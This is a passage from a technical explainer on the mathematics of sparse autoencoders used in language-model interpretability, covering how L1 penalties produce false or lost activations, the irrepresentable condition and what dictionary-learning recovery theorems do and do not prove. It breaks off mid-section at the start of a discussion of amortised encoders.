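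Which atoms L1 selects depends on the angle. If the tilted atoms were less than 54.7 degrees from $u$, their cosine with it would exceed $1/\sqrt3$ and L1 would select the pair. With a hundred perpendicular atoms instead of three, L1 would select them over the pair only if each tilted atom were more than 84 degrees from $x$. The tilted atoms would then be nearly opposite, and each would need a strength above 5 for the pair to produce a vector of length 1. In this arrangement, L1 uses a hundred atoms instead of two only when the two almost cancel, and it is doubtful that such a pair would explain $x$ better.

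L1 can favor a code with more atoms even when the atoms in the smaller code don't cancel each other. Suppose $x$ is the sum of two perpendicular atoms at strength 1, so its length is 1.41 and the two-atom code has an L1 norm of 2. Let the dictionary also contain three atoms evenly spaced around $x$, each with a cosine of 0.9 to it. Together they produce $x$ at a total strength of $1.41/0.9 = 1.57$, or 0.52 each. Because 1.57 is less than 2, minimizing L1 selects these three weaker atoms over the two true features.

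### Idle atoms that respond to shrinkage

The penalised loss can also activate extra atoms even when basis pursuit would return the true code, because shrinkage leaves part of every active feature in the reconstruction error.

Let $x = Da$ for a non-negative code with support $S$ and linearly independent active atoms, and suppose that at first only these atoms are available. As before, $D_S$ contains the active atoms and $G$ their cosines with one another. If all the strengths stay positive, the penalty lowers them by $\lambda G^{-1}\mathbf 1$, which leaves the error

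$$x - \hat x = \lambda\, D_S G^{-1}\mathbf 1.$$

Now make the rest of the dictionary available. An idle atom $d_j$ stays at zero if its inner product with this error is less than $\lambda$. Dividing both sides by $\lambda$ gives

$$\big\langle d_j,\; D_S G^{-1}\mathbf 1\big\rangle < 1 \qquad \text{for every idle atom } j.$$

This is the irrepresentable condition for non-negative codes. For codes whose entries can be positive or negative, the signs of the true strengths replace the list of ones, and the inner product must be below 1 in absolute value. Zhao and Yu named the condition in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso* (2006). The left-hand side is the sum of the coefficients in the best approximation of the idle atom by the active ones, so the condition limits how far the active atoms can represent an idle one.

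The condition does not depend on $\lambda$ or the true strengths, so if it fails, changing $\lambda$ or making the features stronger does not help. Zhao and Yu prove that, when the number of variables is fixed and the amount of data grows, a slightly stricter version of the condition is sufficient for the lasso to find the right variables with the right signs, and a slightly weaker version is necessary. *The sparsity and bias of the Lasso selection in high-dimensional linear regression* (2008) notes that without noise the weaker version is both necessary and sufficient.

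The condition also explains why the penalised loss requires a stricter condition on the dictionary than basis pursuit does. Basis pursuit recovers a code if some vector $w$ passes the test described earlier, but for the penalised loss, the vector that passes must be the shrinkage error divided by $\lambda$. Tropp, in *Recovery of Short, Complex Linear Combinations via ℓ1 Minimization*, credits J.-J. Fuchs with a recovery condition for basis pursuit with real vectors.

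### Thirty-six strong features and one idle atom

The GPT-2 autoencoder of O'Neill and colleagues had about 36 active atoms per input. Suppose 36 active atoms are perpendicular to one another, and one idle atom has the same cosine $c$ to each of them. Then $G$ is the identity matrix, and the condition becomes $36c < 1$. The idle atom will fire if $c$ is above $1/36$, or about 0.028.

Its strength $t$ follows from requiring that the error overlap every active atom by exactly $\lambda$, now including the new one:

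$$t = \lambda\,\frac{36c - 1}{1 - 36c^2}.$$

| Cosine $c$ to each active atom | Idle atom at $\lambda = 0.5$ | True features of strength 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 4.50 |
| 0.03 | 0.04 | 4.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 4.48 |
| 0.1 | 2.03 | 4.30 |

If the true features had strength 500 instead of 5, the middle column would be the same. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the false activation in proportion but never removes it. Basis pursuit requires an exact reconstruction, so it would leave the idle atom at zero in every row if these were the only atoms in the dictionary. The idle atom has a component perpendicular to the other 36, which they could not cancel.

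False activations can be strong. Zhao and Yu give an example with two uncorrelated true variables and a third that has a correlation of 2/3 with each. If the true strengths are 2 and 3 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the noise-free solution gives the true variables strengths of 0.5 and 1.5, and gives the absent third variable 1.5. As the penalty decreases from a high value, the third variable becomes active first and never returns to zero. But if the first true strength is −2 instead of 2, the two overlaps cancel, and a suitable penalty keeps the third variable at zero.

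A ReLU code has no negative strengths, but cosines can have either sign, so the active atoms' effects on an idle atom can still cancel. An idle atom with a cosine of 0.05 to half of the 36 active atoms and −0.05 to the other half would stay inactive. Guarantees that ignore this cancellation are very strict. Zhao and Yu show that the condition holds whenever all correlations are below $1/(2k-1)$, which is the same as the coherence bound. For 36 active atoms the limit is 0.014, while the lowest possible coherence for a dictionary the size of O'Neill and colleagues' is 0.035. *Strong rules for discarding predictors in lasso-type problems* (2010) describes a more favourable result for random supports and signs, in which correlations can be as large as a constant divided by the logarithm of the number of variables.

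Under a normal approximation, a random dictionary with 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions would have at least one idle atom that breaks the condition on about 5% of inputs when 36 strong features are active. With 50 active, about one idle atom per input would break it, and with 100 active, about 80 would. Basis pursuit would still recover nearly all of these codes exactly, because the phase transition for non-negative codes is at about 140 active atoms. A learned dictionary could be worse, because an idle atom related to all the active features would have mostly positive cosines with them.

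Zhao and Yu also measured how often the condition holds for random correlation matrices when all true strengths are positive. These matrices correspond to random atoms in a space with as many dimensions as there are atoms. With 8 atoms and one active, the condition always held. With 256 atoms and 32 active, it held 19.5% of the time, and with 64 active it never held in 1,000 draws. The share of active atoms here is far larger than in a typical sparse autoencoder, so these percentages do not apply to one.

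*Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition* (2013) points out that the condition is a limitation of the lasso rather than of the selection problem. According to Zhao and Yu, searching all subsets with a standard penalty on the number of variables finds the right variables even when the condition fails, given enough data.

### False discoveries on the lasso path

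The lasso path is the set of solutions for all values of $\lambda$, starting with a penalty so high that the code is empty. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) tests whether all the strong features become active before any false ones as $\lambda$ falls, in conditions that ought to favour the lasso. The experiment used 1,000 independent random columns, the equivalent of atoms, in 1,010 dimensions and gave 200 of them a strength of 4. The columns were about 32 units long, so each true feature contributed a vector about 127 units long, while the noise had a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. With so little noise, ranking the features by their ordinary least-squares strengths would almost certainly put all 200 true ones first.

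The lasso did not separate the true variables from the false ones. In one run, when it had found 100 of the 200 true variables, 9 false ones were also active, making up about 8% of all active variables. When it had found all 200, the false share was 19%. Over 100 runs, the first false variable appeared after about 32 true ones on average, and the false share averaged 15% by the time every true variable had been active.

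Su and colleagues attribute this to what they call shrinkage noise. While $\lambda$ is large, the error still contains much of every feature already selected. When enough features are active, this error can overlap with an inactive atom as much as with a genuine feature the lasso has not yet found. Their theorem covers large problems in which a constant fraction of the features is active. For each share of true features found, it gives a minimum proportion of false discoveries that holds for every $\lambda$. The minimum is the same with or without noise.

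Replacing L1 with the count removes the trade-off. Su and colleagues prove that if all true features have the same strength and there are fewer of them than dimensions, a suitable count penalty finds essentially all of them, and the share of selected features that are false approaches zero as the strength grows. The proof does not address how much computation the search requires.

In their main simulation, a fifth of the features were active, compared with about 0.2% in O'Neill and colleagues' autoencoder. A sparser simulation had 1,000 variables in 250 dimensions, with 18 of them active, all well above the noise. When the lasso had selected all 18, an average of 13.4% of its selections were false. Without noise, the average was 1.7%, and three quarters of the runs had no false discoveries.

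The number of active features here, 18, is almost exactly $d/(2\ln n)$, the approximate limit that earlier theory gives for perfect selection when features are strong enough. In another simulation by Su and colleagues, false variables began to appear well before the last true ones only once the number of active features passed this limit. For O'Neill and colleagues' autoencoder, the formula gives about 39, slightly above the average of 36 active atoms, so a typical input would be near the limit if its atoms were random.

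Statisticians often treat the lasso as a first filter for this reason. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) concludes that lasso models tend to contain the true variables along with some noise variables, and suggests using the lasso to choose a small set for a second selection step. One such step sets the smallest strengths to zero and refits the rest. *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012) describes the irrepresentable condition as "always rather strong" and says that this step can often improve the selection under much less restrictive conditions. The cutoff works best when false activations are small, as in the first rows of the table above, but it also removes genuine weak features.

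### Signals spread thinly over many atoms

L1 can also do the opposite and remove a signal made up of many weak activations, as it did with the 400 small random components in an earlier example.

The theory appendix of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* works out how fast such a signal disappears. Let its typical length be $b$, spread as independent Gaussian strengths over $m$ perpendicular atoms, so that each strength has a typical size of $b/\sqrt m$. In the convention used here, the expected squared length that L1 retains is at most

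$$b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-r^2/2}}{r}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda\sqrt m}{b}.$$

The ratio $r$ is the threshold relative to the typical strength of one component. Spreading the same signal over four times as many atoms doubles $r$, and the bound falls exponentially in $r^2$. For $b = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the exact expectation gives the following shares.

| Atoms sharing the signal | Typical strength of each | Squared length retained |
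|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 42% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 15% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 1.2% |
| 256 | 0.125 | less than 0.001% |

These figures allow negative strengths. A non-negative code with the same atoms would also lose all the negative components, which halves each share.

Other sparsity methods lose such signals too. Keeping only the $K$ largest strengths retains on average at most a fraction $\frac{K}{m}(2\ln(2m) + 2)$ of the squared length (proved in the appendix). With $m = 4{,}000$ atoms and $K = 32$, this bound is about 16%. The loss therefore comes from requiring a sparse code, unlike the false discoveries described earlier, which come from L1's shrinkage.

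The paper applies this argument to autoencoder features that researchers have linked to reasoning. A stable cue such as the word "wait" needs only one atom, but the many ways of phrasing a chain of reasoning may need many weakly active ones. In experiments on several language models, adding a few associated tokens to text without reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate "reasoning" features. This result fits the argument, but it would also occur if the language model had no single direction for reasoning. Because the theory assumes a perfect dictionary and optimal codes, the paper presents it only as motivation for the experiments.

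When atoms overlap, L1 can replace many weak features with a single false one. Suppose 36 perpendicular features are each present at strength 0.2, with $\lambda = 0.5$. Each is below the threshold, so none fires. But an atom with a cosine of 0.1 to each has an overlap of $36 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.72$ with the input, so it fires at strength 0.22. The code then contains only this atom, which represents a feature that is absent from the input. A count penalty with the same threshold would also activate the atom, but at its full strength of 0.72.

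### Weak activations in trained autoencoders

Nobody knows the true features in a trained autoencoder, so researchers cannot count false activations directly. Gao and colleagues looked for signs of them by testing how well simple token patterns explain when an atom fires. For each atom in their GPT-2 autoencoders, they took up to 16 random activating examples and cut each one down to the shortest piece of text that still activated the atom at least half as strongly. They combined these pieces into a set of patterns, with wildcards where a token did not matter. They then measured recall, the share of other activations that the patterns match, and precision, the share of pattern matches on which the atom fires.

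At the same dictionary size and a similar number of active atoms, TopK autoencoders had more than 1.5 times the recall of ReLU autoencoders trained with L1, and at least 0.9 times the precision. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the TopK autoencoders have fewer spurious activations. They also say that TopK makes randomly chosen examples of an atom's activity more consistent in meaning, because it effectively sets small activations to zero.

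If L1-trained atoms also fire on unrelated text, we would expect low recall, but low recall could have other causes. The two designs learned different dictionaries, and an atom that tracks an abstract property can fire correctly on text that no short token pattern captures. The measure also records only whether an atom fired, not how strongly, so it does not show whether the unexplained activations were the weak ones.

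The LessWrong post *experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity* describes autoencoders trained on GPT-2 Small with one penalty that smoothly approximates the number of active atoms and another on how often each atom fires. Replacing the first penalty with L1, while keeping the second, gave similar reconstruction error but about twice as many active atoms. This agrees with the idea that L1 adds activations a count penalty would leave out. But the evidence comes from one person's informal runs, and a commenter worried that the autoencoders trained without L1 might owe their advantage to very frequently active atoms that mix several concepts.

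A more direct test would hold a trained dictionary fixed and solve the L1 problem for the same inputs at two values of $\lambda$. In the example with 36 perpendicular atoms and a cosine of 0.05, halving $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.25 halves the false activation from 0.44 to 0.22. A genuine isolated feature with a true strength of 0.94 also has an activation of 0.44 at the higher $\lambda$, but it rises to 0.69 at the lower one. Weak activations that fall with the penalty would therefore probably be products of shrinkage. With overlapping atoms, the test would distinguish false activations from genuine ones less clearly, because a genuine feature's activation could rise or fall.

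## What is proved when the dictionary is learned as well

The guarantees for basis pursuit and the lasso assume a known dictionary. A sparse autoencoder has to learn its dictionary from the same activation vectors it decomposes. This joint problem is not convex even with an L1 penalty, so L1 loses the advantage that first set it apart from closer approximations of the count.

### Two convex halves

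When the dictionary is unknown too, the penalised loss over $N$ inputs is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(\tfrac12\lVert x^{(i)}-Da^{(i)}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert a^{(i)}\rVert_1\Big).$$

*Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?* (Arpit, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) notes that a loss of this kind is convex in the codes for a fixed $D$ and convex in $D$ for fixed codes. Dictionary-learning algorithms therefore usually alternate between updating the codes and updating $D$. Neither step can raise the loss, but the process can stop at a dictionary that is not the best, because the loss is not convex in $D$ and the codes together.

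Suppose half the inputs are $(4,0)$ and half are $(0,4)$, with $\lambda=0.5$. With the atoms $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, each input uses one atom at strength 3.5, and the loss is 1.875, the lowest possible with any dictionary. Swapping the two atoms and their strengths gives the same loss. Halfway between these two solutions, both atoms are $(0.5,0.5)$, both strengths are 1.75 and the loss is 5.81. Restoring the atoms to unit length and choosing the best strengths lowers the loss only to 5.29.

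Any reordering of the $n$ atoms works equally well, so every minimum with $n$ distinct atoms is one of $n!$ equally good ones. For the 16,896 atoms of O'Neill and colleagues' autoencoder, $n!$ has about 64,000 digits. If strengths can be negative, flipping the signs of an atom and its strengths also makes no difference, so the number rises to $2^n n!$, as Geng, Wang and Wright (2011) point out in *On the Local Correctness of ℓ1-minimization for Dictionary Learning*. These copies are harmless for interpretation because they contain the same atoms, apart from order and sign. But Geng and colleagues add that many other minima, with different atoms, cannot be ruled out in advance.

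L1's advantage over a penalty such as the sum of square roots was convexity, but a method that also learns $D$ can get stuck with either penalty. L1 still makes the search for the codes convex while $D$ is fixed, which helps an alternating algorithm, and it still provides a usable slope, which helps an autoencoder too. L1 may also be easier to train with in practice, as Karvonen and colleagues' early trouble with low exponents suggests, but no theorem explains this.

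### When the true dictionary is a local minimum

Theorists usually study a version of the problem without reconstruction error:

$$\min_{D,\,a^{(1)},\dots,a^{(N)}}\;\sum_{i=1}^N\lVert a^{(i)}\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad Da^{(i)}=x^{(i)},\;\; \lVert d_j\rVert_2=1.$$

In these proofs, the inputs are generated from a true dictionary $D^*$ and random sparse codes. $D^*$ is called locally identifiable if it is a local minimum, meaning that small changes to its atoms cannot lower the L1 norm, even after the codes adjust.

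Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, proved the first result of this kind for complete dictionaries, which have exactly as many atoms as dimensions. Such a dictionary allows only one code for each input, $D^{-1}x$, so only the atoms have to be chosen. Geng and colleagues extended the analysis to overcomplete dictionaries. Wu and Yu (2018), in *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, found a nearly exact condition for local identifiability in the complete case. Wang, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning*, then allowed many more distributions of strengths.

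| Result | Atoms | Strengths | Sparsity required | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gribonval and Schnass | $n=d$ | Gaussian, mean zero | $d$ at most of order $1/\mu^2$ | order $d\log d$ |
| Geng and colleagues | $n\ge d$ | Gaussian, mean zero | $k$ at most of order $1/\mu$ | order $n^3k$ |
| Wu and Yu | $n=d$ | Gaussian, mean zero | $k$ at most of order $1/\mu^2$ | order $d\log d$ |
| Wang and colleagues | $n=d$ | any with a density, including non-negative | depends on the distribution | infinitely many |

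The $d\log d$ figures assume that a fixed share of the atoms is active. According to Geng and colleagues, the number of inputs Gribonval and Schnass require is of order $d\log d$ divided by that share. For 768 atoms with 36 active, this is about 109,000 inputs, times an unknown constant. Researchers train autoencoders on billions of activation vectors, so the amount of data would hardly be a problem for a complete dictionary.

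The overcomplete theorem requires many more inputs. With 16,896 atoms and 36 active, $n^3k$ is about $1.7\times10^{14}$, more than four thousand times the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used for their largest autoencoder. This figure leaves out constants and logarithms, and the theorem shows only that so many inputs are sufficient, not that they are necessary. In Geng and colleagues' simulations, $5n\log n$ inputs were enough to recover overcomplete dictionaries almost exactly if the codes were sparse enough, so the theorem's bound is probably much higher than necessary.

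Wu and Yu's limit on the number of active atoms is close to the true one. For larger $k$, they show, the true dictionary is generally not a local minimum at all. Wang and colleagues give an exact version for a complete dictionary in which every pair of atoms has the same positive cosine $\mu$. With mean-zero Gaussian strengths, the true dictionary is a sharp local minimum, one at the bottom of a V-shaped dip, if and only if

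$$\mu\sqrt k<\frac{d-k}{d-1}.$$

In 768 dimensions with $\mu=0.1$, this permits up to 80 active atoms. If all strengths are non-negative, their condition permits up to 422.

A ReLU autoencoder produces non-negative strengths, which Wang and colleagues cover only for complete dictionaries. Geng and colleagues cover overcomplete dictionaries but say their analysis requires strengths with mean zero. None of the four results therefore applies to an overcomplete dictionary with non-negative strengths, even without noise or an encoder.

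### Features that occur together

In three of the four analyses, the active atoms are a random selection, independent of one another or of fixed size. A small example shows why this matters. Let feature 1 point along $(1,0)$ with strength $s$ and feature 2 along $(0,1)$ with strength $t$, both non-negative. Now tilt the first atom towards the second by a small angle $\theta$, so that it becomes $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$. The code for $x=(s,t)$ changes to

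$$\Big(\frac{s}{\cos\theta},\; t-s\tan\theta\Big)\approx(s,\;t-\theta s).$$

If both features are present, the tilted atom already supplies a little of feature 2, so the L1 norm falls by about $\theta s$. If feature 1 is present alone, the second atom must have a strength of $-\theta s$ to cancel the unwanted bit of feature 2, and the L1 norm rises by $\theta s$. Tilting the atom therefore lowers the average L1 norm whenever feature 2 is present in more than half of the inputs that contain feature 1, with each input weighted by the strength of feature 1. For perpendicular features in two dimensions, Wang and colleagues' general condition reduces to this rule, applied to each atom in turn.

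Suppose $s=1$, $t=2$, and feature 2 is present on 60% of the inputs with feature 1. Tilting feature 1's dictionary direction toward feature 2 by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, lowers the L1 norm from 3 to 2.905 when both features are present and raises it from 1 to 1.105 when feature 1 is alone. The average over these inputs falls by 0.015, so the true dictionary is not a local minimum.

Rare, unrelated features easily pass this test, but related ones may not. A feature for Arabic poetry would presumably appear only in Arabic text. If the network also has a feature for Arabic script, nothing opposes tilting the poetry atom towards the script feature. The poetry atom would then partly represent script, and the script atom's activation would be too low on poems. L0 does not reward this tilt as L1 does. Both atoms stay active after a small tilt, so L0 does not change when the features occur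 together, and it rises when the feature whose atom was tilted occurs alone.

In an autoencoder, a ReLU code cannot use the negative strength, so a tilted atom would leave some reconstruction error whenever feature 1 appeared alone. The training loss therefore still penalizes the tilt, but only if feature 1 sometimes appears alone.

### A lower L1 norm at the wrong dictionary

Even when the true dictionary is a local minimum, a different dictionary can have a lower L1 norm. Wang and colleagues construct an example with two perpendicular features in two dimensions, each present with probability 0.67 independently of the other. Their strengths can be positive or negative and have a variance of 101. When both features are present, their strengths are usually nearly equal in size, so the inputs cluster around the two diagonals. When only one is present, the input lies exactly on an axis.

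Rotating both atoms by 45 degrees aligns them with the diagonals. The averages below follow from the distribution that Wang and colleagues specify.

| Dictionary | Average L1 | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|
| True atoms, along the axes | 10.74 | 1.34 |
| Atoms rotated by 45 degrees | 10.59 | 1.78 |

The rotated dictionary gives an L1 norm about 1.5% lower than the true dictionary does. An input near a diagonal needs one large strength and one small strength with the rotated atoms, but two large strengths with the true ones. The rotation therefore lowers the norm for these inputs, and this reduction is larger than the increase for inputs on the axes. The true dictionary has far fewer active features, because the small strengths under the rotated dictionary are almost never exactly zero. The example solves the L1 problem exactly, so a better optimiser would not help.

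The shape of the minimum still distinguishes the true dictionary from the rotated one. At the true dictionary, inputs with one active feature have an exact zero in their codes. Any small rotation makes that zero non-zero, so the L1 norm rises in proportion to the rotation, as $|v|$ does around $v=0$. At the rotated dictionary, the small strengths vary in size and sign, and averaging over them makes the minimum rounded, like that of $v^2$.

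Wang and colleagues prove that, with infinitely many inputs from their models, no complete dictionary can be a sharp local minimum except the true one and its reordered or sign-flipped copies. They turn this into a test that adds a small linear term to the objective. A small enough linear term leaves the minimum of $|v|$ at zero but moves the minimum of $v^2$. They also describe the common practice of running an algorithm from several starting points and keeping the dictionary with the lowest objective. In their example, this would discard the true dictionary if any run found the rotated one. Sharpness would be a better criterion there, although the theorem does not extend to overcomplete dictionaries or noisy inputs.

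### How close training has to start

Local identifiability describes what happens once the atoms are near the truth. Training normally starts from random atoms and can stop at another minimum. Wu and Yu checked their condition with simulations that started an alternating algorithm at the true dictionary. These simulations can show whether the true dictionary is a local minimum, but they do not test whether the algorithm could find it from a random start.

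Wang and colleagues give a distance within which the true dictionary is guaranteed to have the lowest L1 norm. For perpendicular atoms and mean-zero Gaussian strengths, the guarantee covers dictionaries with

$$\lVert D-D^*\rVert_F\le\frac{1}{8\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{d-k}{d-1},$$

where the left-hand side is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all entries. With 768 atoms and 36 active, the limit is 0.084. If the error is spread evenly, each atom has to be within about 0.2 degrees of its target. A typical random dictionary is more than 35 away in total, even after matching its atoms to the true ones as well as possible. The region in which the truth has the lowest L1 norm may be much larger than the guaranteed one, but Wang and colleagues caution that there could be other local minima even inside it.

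The theorems are more useful for showing when L1 minimization cannot recover the true dictionary. If that dictionary is not a local minimum of the L1 objective, then, as Wu and Yu put it, no algorithm can both solve the L1 problem and return the true dictionary. More data or a better starting point cannot fix this.

Dictionary learning does not always require starting near the true dictionary. Wang and colleagues describe a method by Spielman and others that uses linear programs and provably recovers complete dictionaries when the codes have at most about $\sqrt d$ active atoms. A later method by Sun and others works even when a constant fraction of the atoms is active. Both methods work quite differently from training an autoencoder, which adjusts an encoder and a decoder by gradient descent.

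### Proofs about ReLU autoencoders

Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues studied a ReLU autoencoder whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder in *Sparse coding and autoencoders* (2017). Its loss is half the squared reconstruction error, with no L1 term. Sparsity comes from a negative bias. They set this bias using the average feature strength, the number of active features and the coherence of the true dictionary, none of which is known in practice for a language model.

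They first show that if each atom is close enough to its true counterpart, one encoder pass activates the right atoms with high probability. A reading is the true strength plus interference from the other active features, and the bias is just large enough to cancel typical interference. They then prove that the average gradient is small everywhere near the true dictionary. An atom receives a gradient only when it is active, which happens on a share $k/n$ of inputs, so its average gradient would be small anyway. But the theorem shows that for large dictionaries, the gradient becomes negligible even compared with $k/n$.

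A small gradient does not prove that a point is a minimum, because the gradient is also zero at a maximum. The theorem does not follow training from one step to the next. It requires each atom to start within a distance of order $1/k^2$ of its true value, where $k$ is the number of active features. For 36 active features, that distance is below 0.001 if the constant is 1. The coherence must also be below $1/k^2$. The lowest possible coherence for a dictionary the size of O'Neill and colleagues' is 0.035, so $k$ can be at most five. Rangamani and colleagues' experiments suggest that the true dictionary is close to a local minimum, but each input had only about one or two active features.

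Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018), in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, analyze training itself. They use the same tied design and the same loss, again without L1. Each step applies an approximate gradient, averaged over infinitely many fresh inputs, and then rescales every atom to unit length. If the atoms start close enough to the true ones, their error shrinks by a constant factor per step until the learned dictionary is within a small distance of the true one.

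Here "close enough" means a distance of order $1/\ln d$. In 768 dimensions, taking the constant as 1, this is 0.15, or an angle of about 9 degrees, whereas a randomly chosen atom would be nearly perpendicular to its target. For non-negative codes, the coherence must also be below this distance divided by $k$. At the lowest coherence possible for a dictionary the size of O'Neill and colleagues', that allows only four active features. With 36 active features, no dictionary of that size could satisfy the assumptions of either proof, unless the unstated constants are favorable enough.

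Nguyen and colleagues' proof also uses an unusual schedule for the biases, which start at $-1/\ln d$ and shrink towards zero as the atoms improve. Early in training, imperfect atoms receive more interference and need a larger negative bias to stay inactive when their features are absent. But a negative bias also lowers the strengths of the active atoms, much as the L1 penalty does, and the proof fails for any constant bias.

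This failure may be a limitation of the proof rather than of training, at least in the simplest case. With one active feature of strength 1 per input, Nguyen and colleagues' formula for the average gradient gives the update

$$d_i\;\leftarrow\;\big(1-\zeta p\,(c+b)^2\big)\,d_i+\zeta p\,c\,d_i^*,$$

where $d_i^*$ is the true atom, $c$ its cosine with the current one, $p$ the probability that the feature is present, $b$ the bias and $\zeta$ the learning rate. If the cosine is positive and the learning rate moderate, both coefficients are positive, so the step turns the atom towards the truth. Rescaling to unit length then removes the error in its length. A constant bias would therefore work as long as each atom fires only for its own feature. With several active features, interference complicates the calculation.

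In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, recovering the true dictionary depended on where training started. They generated inputs from 10 random atoms in 784 dimensions, with exactly one active per input, and trained autoencoders with 10 hidden units from three starting points: a perturbed copy of the true dictionary, one from principal component analysis, and a random one. Only the perturbed copy led to the true atoms, although with little noise the reconstruction error fell to a low level in all three cases.

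This is about the easiest case of dictionary learning, yet good reconstruction did not identify the features. An L1 penalty could help, because when every input lies along a single true atom, the true dictionary gives the lowest possible L1 norm, and a dictionary that combines several atoms to rebuild the same input gives a higher one. The experiment did not include the penalty, so we don't know whether training with it would reach the true atoms from a random start.

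### A result that does include L1

Arpit and colleagues analyse a broad class of penalties, each a sum of increasing functions of the atoms' average activations. The L1 penalty on a ReLU code belongs to this class, because ReLU activations are non-negative and so equal their absolute values. Arpit and colleagues assume that the inputs have mean zero and equal variance in every direction, and that the entries of the reconstruction error are independent Gaussian variables. They prove that, for a suitable $\lambda$, a gradient step does not raise an atom's average value before the ReLU. This average equals the atom's bias, because the inputs have mean zero. The penalty therefore pushes biases down, which tends to make atoms fire less often.

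The theorem holds for any initial atoms, but it doesn't establish which directions they point in after training. The analysis includes no true dictionary to compare them with, and even a useless dictionary would produce sparse activations if its biases were very negative.

The suitable $\lambda$ can also be extremely large. In the convention used here, with encoder rows of unit length, Arpit and colleagues' sufficient condition for L1 is

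$$\lambda\times(\text{share of inputs on which the atom fires})>\text{typical length of the reconstruction error}.$$

Inputs that meet the theorem's assumptions in 768 dimensions have a length of about 28. If the error is a quarter as long, roughly as in O'Neill and colleagues' autoencoder, the theorem requires a $\lambda$ of about 14 for an atom that fires on half the inputs. The atom's readings have a standard deviation of only 1, so in a working autoencoder a penalty of this size would set almost every activation to zero. For an atom that fires on 0.2% of inputs, the theorem requires a $\lambda$ above 3,000. The biases may well decrease with much smaller penalties, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

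### Recovery theorems from 2025 and 2026

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the picture of superposition used in interpretability and assumes that each feature is present independently with the same probability. In its main theorem, the features that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the arrangements Elhage and colleagues found in small networks. The autoencoder has tied weights and no biases, and its loss omits L1 because newer designs do not use it.

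They prove that the true dictionary minimises this loss, but the codes can still be wrong when the atoms are right. In one of their examples, two features with opposite directions and strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 cancel to 0.2 in the activation vector, and the autoencoder returns strengths of 0.2 and 0. The activation vector is identical to one in which the first feature is present alone at 0.2, so any method that looks for a sparse code would make the same mistake.

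The error in the other example comes partly from the encoder. Three features at 120 degrees to one another have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so the sparsest non-negative code that reconstructs the input exactly is $(0.4,0.2,0)$, which also has the lowest L1 norm of any such code. The encoder returns $(0.3,0,0)$, which neither matches the true code nor reconstructs the input exactly.

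Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit where the probability that a feature is absent approaches 1. With the number of features fixed, almost every non-empty input then contains a single feature, so no other feature can interfere with it or cancel it. A dictionary of 16,896 features with an average of 36 active per input is far from this limit, even though each feature is absent from about 99.8% of inputs. For 99% of non-empty inputs to contain just one feature, each feature could be present in only about one input in 850,000.

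*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) instead proves recovery for an algorithm that adapts the biases during training. The guarantee holds for that algorithm under its model of the data, not for ordinary training with an L1 penalty.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) use a definition of identifiability that doesn't refer to a true dictionary. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data would give approximately the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the atoms. Researchers can measure this on a real language model, where nobody knows the true features. Their theory concerns variants of TopK, which limit the number of active features directly and have no L1 term.

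Their result depends on accurate reconstruction, enough data and sufficiently varied combinations of active atoms. For example, no two atoms may always occur together. It also needs a weaker form of restricted isometry, which covers only the combined supports of pairs of codes that the autoencoder actually produces, rather than every possible set of atoms. This weaker condition can be checked on a trained autoencoder, and it does not penalise a dictionary for similar atoms that never appear in the same pair of codes. Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes, so conditions on the codes are necessary.

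Nelson and colleagues point out that poor agreement between training runs rules out reliable recovery of the true dictionary, but runs can agree without recovering it. In Wang and colleagues' two-feature example, runs that all found the rotated dictionary would agree perfectly and all be wrong.

| Result | L1 in the loss | Required start | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rangamani and colleagues | No | within order $1/k^2$ of each true atom | gradient is small near the truth |
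| Nguyen and colleagues | No | within order $1/\ln d$ of each true atom | gradient descent approaches the truth |
| Arpit and colleagues | Yes, as one case | anywhere | a large enough penalty lowers the biases |
| Cui and colleagues | No | not considered | codes are exact in the limit of one feature per input |
| Nelson and colleagues | No | not considered | separate runs agree, under conditions on the codes |

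The proofs that L1 can recover a dictionary apply to methods that optimise every code exactly, and the proofs that training moves an autoencoder towards the true dictionary don't include an L1 penalty. None of these results shows that an L1-trained ReLU autoencoder finds an overcomplete dictionary from a random start. The evidence that it can is experimental and mixed. Conjecture's autoencoders recovered artificial features even though some tended to occur together, so the theorems' requirements are clearly stricter than necessary. But in a small network, Bal's L1 dictionaries missed some features that TopK found.

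## What is lost when one encoder pass replaces optimisation

The recovery theorems for L1 assume a separate optimisation for each input, whereas a sparse autoencoder applies one trained encoder to all inputs. The encoder is amortised, meaning that the optimisation happens once, during training. The amortisation gap is the difference in quality between the encoder's code and the best code available for the same input.

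### The encoder as a first step

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) is a simple way to minimise the penalised loss when the dictionary is fixed. Each step moves the code a short distance down the slope of the reconstruction term and then applies soft thresholding. For non-negative codes, the step is

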